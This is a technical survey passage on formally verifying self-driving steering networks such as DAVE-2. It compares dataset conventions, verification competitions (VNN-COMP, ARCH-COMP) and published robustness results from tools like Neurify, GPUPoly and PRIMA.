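The size of the Udacity test set is unclear. Wang and colleagues give 5,614 images, while Shriver and colleagues give 15,837. A team that reports results for "ten random Udacity test images" should publish the images or their file names, since another team may draw from a different set.

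The steering wheel has only one position at any moment, so the images from the central camera and both side cameras get the same label. Researchers who use a side-camera image must correct its label, as NVIDIA did for its shifted views, before treating it as the desired command. DroNet's designers avoided this by using only the central camera.

Sully Chen and the company comma.ai also each released a public collection of steering recordings, but neither appears in any of the verification work in the table.

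### No correct answer for an altered image

A dataset provides recorded images that a researcher can use as centre points for the input sets given to a verifier, such as pixel balls. The reference output for each centre point is either the recorded label or the network's output on that image. The dataset does not include correct commands for the altered images in each set, because those images were not recorded during a drive.

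Researchers fill this gap with an assumption, usually that the correct command stays about the same. Pei and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that writing down the right angle for every situation would amount to recreating a human driver, whereas it is easy to require that the angle stay similar on the same road in different light. They also point out that many slightly different angles are safe, which is a reason to allow some tolerance. Zhong and colleagues follow *DeepTest* in making the same assumption when they add artificial rain and fog. They count an output as correct if it is within a threshold of the original output.

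The assumption is sound for tiny pixel changes and fairly safe for moderate changes in brightness, but much weaker for changes that move the road within the image. Pei and colleagues shift images by up to 10 pixels and require the steering command to change by no more than 0.1, or 5.7 degrees if the unit is radians. On an image 100 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 10 pixels looks much like the view from a car pointing in a slightly different direction. NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 to steer back in response to such views. A verifier could therefore report a counterexample in which the network steers as its designers intended.

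Mirroring is the extreme case because it turns a left bend into a right bend. Pei and colleagues applied it to image classifiers but left it out for the driving networks because it would be unrealistic.

Most verification studies also use few centre points. Wang, Pei and Shriver each used ten images per experiment, so each image accounts for ten percentage points of the reported pass rate.

### The recorded label or the network's own output

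Local robustness takes the network's own output on the recorded image x₀ as the reference, so every altered image x must satisfy

|N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ

A researcher can instead take the recorded command y₀ as the reference and require

|N(x) − y₀| ≤ δ.

Pei et al., Bukhari et al., and Ghalan et al. use the network's own output, N(x₀). Shriver et al. report that Wang et al. did too. For their own DAVE-2 properties, Shriver et al. switched to the recorded label, y₀.

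The same network can pass with one reference and fail with the other. Suppose the driver held the wheel straight, so y₀ is 0 degrees, and δ is 10 degrees. If the network outputs 7 degrees on the unaltered image and the allowed pixel changes can move its output to anything between 3 and 11 degrees, it passes when the reference is its own output, because it never moves more than 4 degrees. It fails when the reference is the label, because 11 is greater than 10. If the network instead outputs −8 degrees and pixel changes can move its output to anything between −9 and 9 degrees, it passes when the reference is the label, because it stays within 10 degrees of 0. It fails when the reference is its own output, because it can move up to 17 degrees.

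A simple inequality connects the two:

|N(x) − y₀| ≤ |N(x) − N(x₀)| + |N(x₀) − y₀|.

The last term is the network's error on the unaltered image, which takes a single run to compute. If a verifier proves that the output moves by at most 4 degrees and the error is 7 degrees, the output stays within 11 degrees of the label. If a paper reports this error for each image, readers can convert a limit around the original output into one around the label, or the reverse, although the converted limit may be looser than necessary.

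Shriver and colleagues wanted to check the same ten properties on many networks. Labels suit this purpose because they stay fixed, while a property that refers to a network's output changes with the network. However, some label-based properties are false before any pixel changes. If the copy's errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about one unaltered image in twenty would violate a 10-degree limit. The verifier can then return that image as a counterexample, which shows that the network is inaccurate on that image but not whether it is robust.

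To isolate the effect of fog or darkness, Ghalan and colleagues subtracted the network's output on the clear image, which they state is "not ground truth". Every network therefore passes the test for clear conditions, because the deviation is zero by construction. The team relied on simulated drives to check that the networks steer well in clear conditions.

### The steering wheel or the road wheels

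Limits based on Udacity's labels refer to the angle of the steering wheel, while Ghalan and colleagues use the angle of the front wheels. Their safety limit is 0.84 degrees (0.0120 of 70 degrees) for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour.

At a typical ratio of 15 to 1 between steering-wheel and front-wheel angles, Shriver's 10 degrees correspond to about 0.67 degrees at the front wheels, slightly stricter than Ghalan's limit. Wang's 30 degrees correspond to 2 degrees, more than twice that limit. Mistaking Shriver's 10 degrees for a front-wheel angle would make the property seem to allow twelve times Ghalan's limit. The comparison is rough because Ghalan's limit applies to an average along the route, while the other two apply to single images.

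Bojarski and colleagues avoided the problem by using 1/r, where r is the turning radius, which describes the car's path and does not depend on the car's geometry. For Ghalan's car, an error of 0.84 degrees changes 1/r by about 0.005 per metre, which on a straight road would put the car on a curve with a radius of about 205 metres. The case for such a unit is even clearer with DroNet, because a drone has neither a steering wheel nor road wheels.

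### Random splits and splits by road

Researchers usually hold out part of a dataset to measure a network's error on images it did not learn from. Choosing that part at random works badly for driving video, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. At ten images a second and 15 metres per second, a car moves only 1.5 metres between images. If a random 90 per cent of the images go into training, there is a 99 per cent chance that the training set includes at least one of a held-out image's two neighbours.

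Shriver and colleagues trained the network on 90 per cent of Udacity's training images and used the other 10 per cent for validation, to choose the best version of the network. They took the centre points for their properties from the separate test set. That is safer than taking them from the validation images, but it tests the network on new roads only if the test and training images were recorded on different roads.

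A proof holds for its input set wherever the centre image came from, but the way the data is split affects how to interpret a pass rate. A network is likely to be more accurate near its training images, so label-based properties will tend to hold more often there. If a verifier proves nine out of ten properties around such images, that rate may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar road.

A split by road keeps whole roads out of training. Ghalan and colleagues do this for only one part of their method, the 1.85-second duration, which they chose from drives on the highway and used unchanged on the arterial, where corners are tighter and there are more straight sections. They trained the networks on the same routes that supplied the images for verification. Their results therefore apply to new weather on roads used in training, and a test on a new road would require networks trained without it.

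## Are steering networks part of the standard verification competitions?

Steering networks are apparently not part of the standard verification competitions. VNN-COMP, the main competition for neural network verifiers, had 30 benchmarks in 2026. None of the 24 in its regular track maps a road-camera image to a steering command, and probably none of the other six does. A second competition, ARCH-COMP, tests controllers together with the systems they control. Two of its benchmarks involve cars, but neither uses a camera. Verifier developers therefore have no shared yearly test on steering networks, and the published results come from separate papers that use different networks and properties.

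### How VNN-COMP works

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Each problem, or "instance", consists of a trained network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours, so a benchmark with 100 instances can allow 216 seconds each. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing loses points on average unless at least 15 in 16 guesses are right. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the same scoring for the previous year. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool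 on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 18 instances count as much as one with 1,080.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Writing a steering property for the competition

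The competition stores each network's layers and weights in an ONNX file and the property to verify in a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet, so it contains the negation of the output condition.

Suppose a network outputs degrees, the driver's recorded command y₀ is 2 degrees, and the property is that the command stays within 10 degrees of y₀. A counterexample is then an allowed image for which the output is at least 12 or at most −8. In the older version of the format, VNN-LIB 1.0, the file would look like this:

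```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
; one such line for every other pixel value
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.49))
(assert (<= X_0 0.51))
; two such lines for every other pixel value

(assert (or (and (>= Y_0 12.0)) (and (<= Y_0 -8.0))))
```

X_0 is the first pixel value and Y_0 is the steering command. A verifier reports "unsat" if it shows that no values satisfy all the conditions together, which proves the property, and "sat" if it finds a counterexample. Because an output of exactly 12 degrees counts as a violation in this file, "unsat" proves that the command stays strictly between −8 and 12 degrees.

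For DAVE-2, the file would need 79,200 lines to limit the 39,600 input values, but still only one line for the output. The numbers in that line must be in the network's unit. A limit of 10 degrees is 0.1745 for a network that outputs radians, and 0.143 for the CARLA networks, which output a fraction of 70 degrees. A researcher who wants to use the network's own output as the reference instead of the label runs the network once on the unaltered image and replaces y₀ in the file with the result.

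### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the programs differed in what they accepted. Version 1.0 also could not express properties that involved several networks or applied one network several times. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports both kinds of property, as well as nonlinear operations.

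A researcher could now state, for example, that a student network's steering command stays within 2 degrees of the original network's command for every image in a set, or that mirroring an image reverses the command, up to some tolerance. Such properties are no easier to prove than they were in version 1.0, where stating them required first merging the two networks, or two copies of the same network, into a single ONNX file.

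All 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 came in both versions, and four of the six extended ones came only in version 2.0.

### Checking a counterexample

Computers round numbers, so a verifier and the program that checks its answer can compute slightly different outputs for the same image. Earlier editions of the competition therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by up to a small fixed tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to a slightly different one.

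Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet its conditions exactly. If the file limits a pixel value to 0.51 and the tool returns an image with 0.510001, the counterexample is invalid. To check the output, the organisers run the network on the image with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against another tool that reported the property as proved.

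This tolerance equals a steering angle of about 0.006 degrees for a network that outputs radians and 0.007 degrees for the CARLA networks. Both are less than one per cent of the safety limit that Ghalan and colleagues use.

The rule can still leave contradictory results. On the 2026 cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and the French verifier PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated. A borderline counterexample probably explains this, though Ladner and colleagues do not comment on it.

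### The 2026 benchmarks and earlier editions

None of the 24 regular benchmarks is a steering network. They include image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, databases, malware detection and sentence classification. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of them and list the other, MalBeWare, as malware classification.

The organisers have not yet published descriptions of the six extended benchmarks. Two are variants of ACAS Xu, one comes from Collins Aerospace, and two concern traffic signs and cruise control. The sixth, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, may be unrelated to driving despite its name, because Smart Turn is also the name of an open-source model that detects when a person has finished speaking.

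The evidence for earlier years is less direct. The competition reuses many benchmarks, and at least 16 of the 25 from 2025 returned in some form in 2026. Of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, 16 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and none of these appears to be a steering network. This comparison would miss a steering benchmark that the competition used once and then dropped, but anyone can check for one in the public repository that the organisers keep for each year.

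### The benchmarks closest to driving

The cGAN benchmark is the closest in subject to steering. Each of its networks joins an image generator to a second network. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The second network uses the picture to estimate the distance. The property to be proved is that when the five inputs vary within small ranges, the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than that of the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but does not cover images from a real camera.

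LinearizeNN uses a similar construction for an aircraft on a taxiway. An image generator feeds a controller, so the combined network takes as input the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers describing the surroundings. The property requires the controller's output to stay within a band around a linear function of these inputs. Properties written in VNN-LIB 1.0 could not compare an output with an input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output.

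The traffic sign benchmark uses networks that classify photographs of German road signs. The networks' weights, and in some layers their signals, can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and computation. The property to verify is ordinary local robustness to pixel changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps.

The other two are extended benchmarks without descriptions. The name CCTSDB-YOLO joins the names of a Chinese traffic-sign dataset and a family of object detectors, and only two of the benchmark's inputs vary. The cruise control benchmark has one network. Cruise control networks usually need no camera. For example, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained small networks that take the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance to it, and output an acceleration. The 2026 cruise control benchmark may be similar.

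In the table, the first number is how many instances the tool correctly reported as proved, and the second is how many correct counterexamples it found. A dash means the tool did not take part or solved nothing.

| Tool | cGAN (21) | LinearizeNN (60) | Traffic signs (45) | CCTSDB-YOLO (39) | Cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 + 12 | 59 + 1 | 0 + 36 | 11 + 28 | 34 + 16 |
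| Vibecheck | 8 + 12 | 59 + 1 | 0 + 22 | 11 + 28 | 32 + 17 |
| PyRAT | 8 + 11 | 59 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 11 + 28 | 32 + 17 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 + 12 | 59 + 1 | – | – | – |
| NNV | 0 + 11 | 59 + 1 | – | 11 + 28 | 18 + 1 |
| CORA | 0 + 7 | 59 + 1 | – | – | – |
| n2v | 0 + 6 | 53 + 1 | – | – | 23 + 16 |
| nnenum | 0 + 1 | 59 + 1 | – | – | – |
| Bright | – | 59 + 1 | – | – | – |
| SobolBox | 9 + 10, 2 wrong | 59 + 1 | – | – | – |
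| SuperSimple | – | 14 + 1 | – | – | – |
| Agate | 18 wrong | 1 wrong | – | – | – |

Agate's wrong answers came largely from a bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

LinearizeNN and CCTSDB-YOLO no longer distinguish between the leading tools. Both have very few varying inputs. So does cGAN, but its difficulty comes from its networks, which have up to 68 million parameters. In the traffic sign benchmark, every pixel can change, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the other nine remain unresolved.

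A benchmark from aircraft maintenance, Collins-RUL-CNN, resembles a steering problem more closely in form. Its convolutional ReLU networks estimate a component's remaining lifetime from sensor readings. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, so the largest is about the size of DAVE-2. Seven tools solved all 62 instances. But the networks take only 400 to 800 input values, of which 2 to 16 change in the robustness properties. Current verifiers can evidently handle networks that predict one continuous number, so steering networks are probably harder because so many pixels change.

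### A correct answer without a proof

The competition does not require a tool to show how it reached "proved". SobolBox tests many selected inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still received full marks on LinearizeNN. It scored −110 points on cGAN, with 19 correct answers and two wrong ones.

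A tool loses points for a wrong "proved" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the benchmark of image-classifying transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's score therefore does not show whether it was far better than the other tools or wrong. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

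### ARCH-COMP and closed-loop control

VNN-COMP is open loop, meaning that it tests a network's outputs but not the effects of those outputs. ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop systems, in which the network repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses a control command, and equations determine how the system moves. The aim is to prove that a property holds on every path the system can take from a set of starting states.

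*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four tools on 12 benchmarks, without ranking the tools. All the controllers take numbers such as positions, speeds and angles as input, rather than camera images.

In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration. For five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres at 30 metres per second. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, proved in 3.2 seconds that the network meets this requirement for starting gaps between 79 and 100 metres.

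Another benchmark comes closer to steering, because the network controls the speed and heading of a simplified car. The car has to reach a small target region within ten seconds, with nearly the right heading and speed. CORA took 8 seconds to prove this, but only for starting positions within a square 0.05 units wide.

The training method can also have a large effect on verification time. In a benchmark where a robot must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds for a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

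A steering network takes an image as input, so verifying one would also require equations that describe the camera image from every position the car could reach, which these benchmarks do not provide.

### Why steering networks are missing

Ladner and colleagues do not explain why steering networks are absent from VNN-COMP. According to the competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, outside researchers can propose benchmarks and the tool teams vote on them. A benchmark needs votes from half the teams to enter the regular track and one vote to enter the extended track. Every benchmark in the 2025 and 2026 votes received at least one, so the teams did not vote out a steering benchmark in those years. The most likely explanation, inferred from these votes, is that nobody proposed one.

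The published rules would not exclude a steering network. The competition already includes networks with a single output and VGG-16, whose input is larger than DAVE-2's. The 200 properties that *DNNV* repackaged for the small DAVE would fit into six hours at 108 seconds each. A proposer would have to supply the networks as ONNX files, the properties in VNN-LIB, and a program that generates new instances from a random seed, for example by selecting different road images each time.

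## What has been proved about small changes to a single image?

Researchers have proved limits on a steering network's command when every pixel value can change independently by one or two grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. The limits are wide, roughly 10 to 30 degrees at the steering wheel. Proofs cover larger changes when all pixels have to change together, for example when the whole image gets brighter.

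### Four kinds of small change

All these proofs concern local robustness. The command for an altered image x must stay within δ of either the network's output on the recorded image x₀ or the driver's recorded command. The properties differ in which altered images they include. Wang and colleagues used four input conditions when they ran Neurify on their small copy of DAVE-2:

- pixel ball: |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j
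- total change: Σⱼ |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε
- brightness: xⱼ = x₀ⱼ + b for every j, with one number b between −ε and ε
- contrast: xⱼ = c · x₀ⱼ for every j, with one factor c between 1 and ε

These sets differ enormously in size. If each of DAVE-2's 39,600 pixel values can change by up to 2 grey levels in either direction, the pixel ball contains up to 5^39,600 images, a number with 27,680 digits. If the changes to all pixel values can total at most 2 grey levels, there are about 3.1 billion images, and if the only change is a uniform brightness shift of at most 2 grey levels, there are five.

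A computer can quickly run a network on five images, or on all 201 images that can be made by changing the brightness by up to 100 levels, brighter or darker. For brightness, the only extra cases a verifier checks are therefore the values between whole grey levels, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

Verifiers usually treat pixel values as continuous, although cameras store them as whole numbers. A proof therefore covers every image in the set that a camera could store, plus infinitely many with fractional pixel values. A counterexample may be one of these fractional images, and rounding its values to whole numbers can remove the violation.

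### How Neurify computes its bounds

Neurify's predecessor, ReluVal, represents each neuron by a symbolic interval, a formula in the input pixels. These formulas show when two neurons depend on the same pixels. When a ReLU neuron's input can be either positive or negative, ReluVal replaces the formula with two numbers, zero and the neuron's largest possible value.

Neurify keeps a formula in this case too. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Neurify encloses the output between two parallel lines:

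u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The two-pixel network from the introduction shows the effect. It steers 10(h₁ + h₂) degrees, where h₁ = ReLU(d), h₂ = ReLU(−d), and d is the difference between the two pixels, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. For h₁ the slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and for h₂ it is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. This gives

0.75d ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.75d + 0.075

−0.25d ≤ h₂ ≤ −0.25d + 0.075.

Adding the two lines and multiplying by 10 puts the command between 5d and 5d + 1.5 degrees, or between −0.5 and 3 degrees over the whole range of d. ReluVal's method gives 0 to 4 degrees, and the true range is 0 to 3. Neurify's upper limit is exact here, but its lower limit is worse than ReluVal's. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also notes that Neurify's range does not always lie inside ReluVal's. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues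 found that Neurify's output ranges were on average about half as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic.

If the bounds do not settle a property, Neurify passes the relaxed constraints to a linear solver, which looks for an input that would break the property. If none exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, Neurify runs the real network on it, because the relaxation may have produced a false alarm. After a false alarm, Neurify splits the most influential undetermined neuron and calls the solver on each case.

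Neurify also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up after every calculation, so that accumulated rounding errors in the bounds cannot make it "prove" a false property. This precaution has a practical basis, since Wang and colleagues report that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two networks for which the property held.

### Ten images from Udacity

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on their network of 10,276 ReLU neurons to check whether the steering command stayed within 30 degrees of the original for ten random Udacity images. Each property had a time limit of one hour on a server with eight processor cores. The table gives the number of images out of ten. ε is in grey levels, except for contrast, where it is a factor.

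| Change | ε | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pixel ball | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Pixel ball | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Pixel ball | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pixel ball | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Brightness | 80 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Brightness | 90 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Brightness | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
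| Contrast | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Including the properties on total change, Wang and colleagues count 80 proved, 82 violated and 58 undecided.

The pixel-ball counterexamples are probably the most informative result. For each of the ten images, some change of at most 8 grey levels per pixel value, about 3 per cent of the scale, changes the steering command by 30 degrees or more. The proofs are less informative, because 30 degrees is a loose limit and ten images are a small sample. Five proofs out of ten at ε = 1 are compatible with a true share of provable images between about 19 and 81 per cent.

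Wang and colleagues write the brightness condition as X − ε ≤ X′ ≤ X + ε, which taken literally is the same as the pixel ball. Their results show that they mean a uniform shift, since all ten images pass at 10 grey levels for brightness and all ten fail at 10 for the pixel ball. Neurify handles the shift by repeatedly halving the range of b. Five halvings split a range from −10 to 10 into 32 pieces. Neurify can treat each piece as a pixel ball with a radius of about 0.3 grey levels around a slightly brighter or darker image, which is small enough for its bounds to work well.

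Some of the contrast results show very little. A factor of 0.99 or 1.01 changes even the brightest possible pixel by only 2.55 grey levels, so the 20 proofs at these factors are close to trivial. A factor of 2.5 pushes every pixel value above 102 past the maximum of 255. Unless the program caps these values, a counterexample near that factor may not match any image a camera can produce.

### SDLV turns angles into classes

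Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *SDLV*, adapted DLV, an existing tool for image classifiers. DLV starts from the values an image produces in some layer of the network. It changes these values step by step, maps the changes back to the image, and looks for a point where the class changes. A steering network has no classes, so Wu and colleagues had to define when two steering commands count as the same.

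Their definition has three conditions. The command for the altered image must differ from the driver's recorded command by at most μ times the network's root mean squared error, where μ is adjustable, and by at most ξ degrees. These two conditions limit the same quantity, so only the stricter one has any effect. The altered image must also have the same neuron coverage as the original, which means that the same share of the network's neurons has an output above 0.2. In a convolutional layer, the calculation uses the average of each feature map.

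The coverage condition is hard to justify. Wu and colleagues support it with 3,000 test images, on which coverage and steering angle had a rank correlation of −0.25. This correlation is statistically significant but weak, accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ranks. An altered image can count as a violation because one more neuron became active, even if the steering command is unchanged. In one of their published counterexamples, the command changed by 2.3 degrees, from 2.57 to 0.23, although they elsewhere treat changes of up to 6 degrees as acceptable.

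The network used NVIDIA's layer arrangement but took larger images, 240 pixels wide and 135 high, and had more than a million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on Sully Chen's public recordings. They tested 100 random images with the limits μ² = 5 and ξ = 5, and capped the number of values each search could change in the first hidden layer instead of its running time. SDLV's success rate in finding counterexamples was 37 per cent with at most 50 changed values, 52 per cent with 150 and 73 per cent with 300. The testing tool *DeepTest* reached 19 per cent. With 150 values, SDLV's rate fell from 63 per cent at μ² = 4 and ξ = 4 to 42 per cent at μ² = 6 and ξ = 6.

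SDLV found no counterexample for the remaining images, but this does not prove that none exists. In theory, DLV can provide a proof if its search covers the whole region around the image in steps small enough to miss nothing. In the experiment, however, the search followed a single path and stopped after 50, 150 or 300 values. Wu and colleagues write that it explores "a proportion of dimensions".

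That proportion may be much smaller than they believed. They give the first layer 1,824 dimensions, which is exactly the number of trainable parameters in DAVE-2's first convolutional layer. For an image of this size, the layer would output about 187,000 values, so 300 of them would be 0.16 per cent of the layer, not 16 per cent. As it was run, SDLV is a testing tool, and its "safe" results are not sound guarantees.

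The same group later replaced its way of judging the angle. In *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues use a method from fail-safe trajectory planning to decide whether a command is acceptable, but they still use DLV for the search.

### GPUPoly and PRIMA on the full-size network

A research group at ETH Zurich used two sound but incomplete verifiers, GPUPoly and PRIMA, to obtain the first useful bounds for a network with all 107,032 of DAVE-2's neurons.

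GPUPoly bounds each neuron's value between linear formulas, as Neurify does, and traces these formulas back through the layers to the input. For L layers of N neurons, the work grows with L²N³, compared with LN² for interval arithmetic, according to slides titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*. Doubling the width of every layer therefore multiplies the work by eight instead of four. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, made the method practical by running it on a graphics processor and using the fact that most neurons in a convolutional network connect to only a few others. They report proving robustness for an image classifier with a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds.

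PRIMA adds constraints on several neurons at once. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive inputs a and b, and the verifier has the constraint |a| + |b| ≤ 2. The sum of their outputs cannot exceed 2. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately bounds their outputs above by the lines (a + 2)/2 and (b + 2)/2. At a = b = 1, each bound is 1.5, so the verifier can only prove that the sum is at most 3. A joint constraint on the pair gives the correct limit of 2.

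Computing such constraints exactly can take several minutes for a group of four neurons. PRIMA instead splits each group into cases by the signs of the inputs, so that every ReLU is linear within each case, and then computes an approximate shape that encloses all the cases. This takes less than 50 milliseconds for four neurons, although in practice PRIMA uses many overlapping groups of three. A linear solver then combines all the constraints.

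Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) trained a copy of DAVE-2 on 31,834 Udacity images for the steering experiment in *PRIMA*. The labels for Udacity's original test set were no longer available, so they held out one of the remaining recordings, which has 1,974 images, and verified every 20th image, or about 99 in all. Holding out a whole recording also keeps near-identical neighbouring frames from being split between the training and test data.

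For each image, the verifiers GPUPoly and PRIMA computed the range of steering commands they could not rule out, and from it the largest possible error relative to the driver's command, rather than checking whether the image passed a fixed limit δ. Without any pixel changes, the network's mean absolute error was 7.37 degrees. With changes of up to 1 grey level, GPUPoly proved that the mean error cannot exceed 10.35 degrees, and PRIMA lowered that bound to 10.17. The worst such changes therefore add at most 2.8 degrees on average, which is less than the network's error on unchanged images. PRIMA improved the bound by only 0.18 degrees but took 130 seconds per image, compared with 1.55 for GPUPoly.

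PRIMA is more useful at 2 grey levels, where the range of possible commands was 16.54 degrees wide on average with PRIMA and 19.63 with GPUPoly. To see how loose these ranges might be, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for the most harmful pixel changes. The commands it finds are certainly possible, so the true limits lie between the attack's results and the proved ones. PRIMA reduced the gap between the attack's error figure and the proved one by more than 20 per cent compared with GPUPoly.

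Some images may have a much wider range than the average, but the average still allows a rough comparison with Neurify. If the average width is 16.54 degrees, at most 55 per cent of the images can have a width of 30 degrees or more, so at least 44 per cent meet Wang's 30-degree limit at 2 grey levels. The actual share is probably much higher. Neurify proved that limit for one image in ten at the same setting, on a network with a tenth as many neurons.

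Better verifiers explain only part of the difference. The Zurich network had adversarial training, in which a program searches for harmful pixel changes to each training image and the network learns from the altered image. Such training makes the output less sensitive to small changes and the bounds tighter. Writing about image classifiers, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues point out that adversarial training reduces accuracy and that normally trained networks are harder to verify and more relevant. Neither study ran both verifiers on the same steering network, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the training.

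Newer verifiers should do better, but no one appears to have published pixel-ball results for a full-size DAVE-2 using tools from 2025 or 2026. In 2021, β-CROWN, now part of α,β-CROWN, supported only classifiers. Ghalan and colleagues have since used CROWN-type bounds on steering networks nearly as large as the full-size DAVE-2, but for rendered weather rather than pixel balls.

### When the guarantee is a probability

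Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, present a statistical framework that searches for weaknesses under image changes too small for a person to notice and gives probabilistic guarantees on the network's behaviour.

The probability in such a guarantee can be taken over road images or over altered versions of one image. In the first case, it estimates how often the network is robust on roads like those where the images were taken. In the second, the altered versions are drawn at random from the allowed set, and the guarantee puts an upper limit on the share of alterations that change the steering command by more than δ.

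This second kind of statement is far weaker than a proof when the set has tens of thousands of dimensions. Suppose small changes affect the command linearly and each of n pixel values has the same influence w. The most harmful change moves every value by ε in the bad direction and shifts the command by nεw. If each value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only εw√(n/3).

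The worst change moves the command √(3n) times as far as a typical random change, or about 345 times as far for DAVE-2. If the worst change moves the command by 30 degrees, random changes typically move it by less than a tenth of a degree. The chance that a random change has even half the effect of the worst one is less than one in 10^2,149. Real networks respond more strongly to some pixels than to others, which lowers the ratio, but usually not by enough for random sampling to find the worst case.

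A probabilistic guarantee over random alterations can be correct even if a dangerous alteration exists. It is reasonable evidence that the network tolerates random sensor noise, provided the random draws resemble that noise, but it gives hardly any evidence that the network would withstand an attacker, who chooses the alteration deliberately.

### Do pixel balls matter for driving?

A common objection to pixel balls is that they contain no realistic disturbance. Clouds, shadows, a dirty lens or a slight camera movement change many pixels by far more than 2 grey levels. Even mild sensor noise usually falls outside the ball. If each of DAVE-2's 39,600 input values had independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half a grey level, about 92 per cent of the noisy images would have at least one value that moved by more than 2 levels. The ball describes noise poorly because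 it excludes an image if even one value changes too much, but includes every coordinated pattern of changes within the limit.

Brightness and contrast properties come closer to real conditions, but a passing cloud does not change every pixel by the same amount. Exhaustive testing is also nearly enough to check these properties.

One argument for pixel balls is that they are useful for comparing verifiers, because any researcher can reproduce the same problem from an image and a radius. Steering studies so far have made poor use of this advantage, since Wang, Wu and Müller all used different networks, images and output conditions. Shriver and colleagues came closest to a common test by running several verifiers on the same properties.

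Another reply is that a proof rules out small deliberate attacks. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) examines attacks that alter an image to change the steering angle a network predicts. Searching for such attacks does not reliably rule them out. Wang and colleagues took 60 properties of digit classifiers for which Neurify had found counterexamples and ran a well-known attack on each. Even with 20 random starting points, the attack found only 47 per cent of the violations.

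The practical value of these proofs depends on the attacker. Someone who can alter the data between the camera and the network need not stay within 2 grey levels, because nobody in the car is checking the images. Someone who can only change the scene, for example by putting a sticker on the road, alters a few pixels by a large amount, which a pixel ball does not cover. A limit on total change would cover it only if ε were very large, since turning just 100 black pixels white in all three colours is a total change of 76,500 grey levels.

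## What can be done when a steering network is too large to verify?

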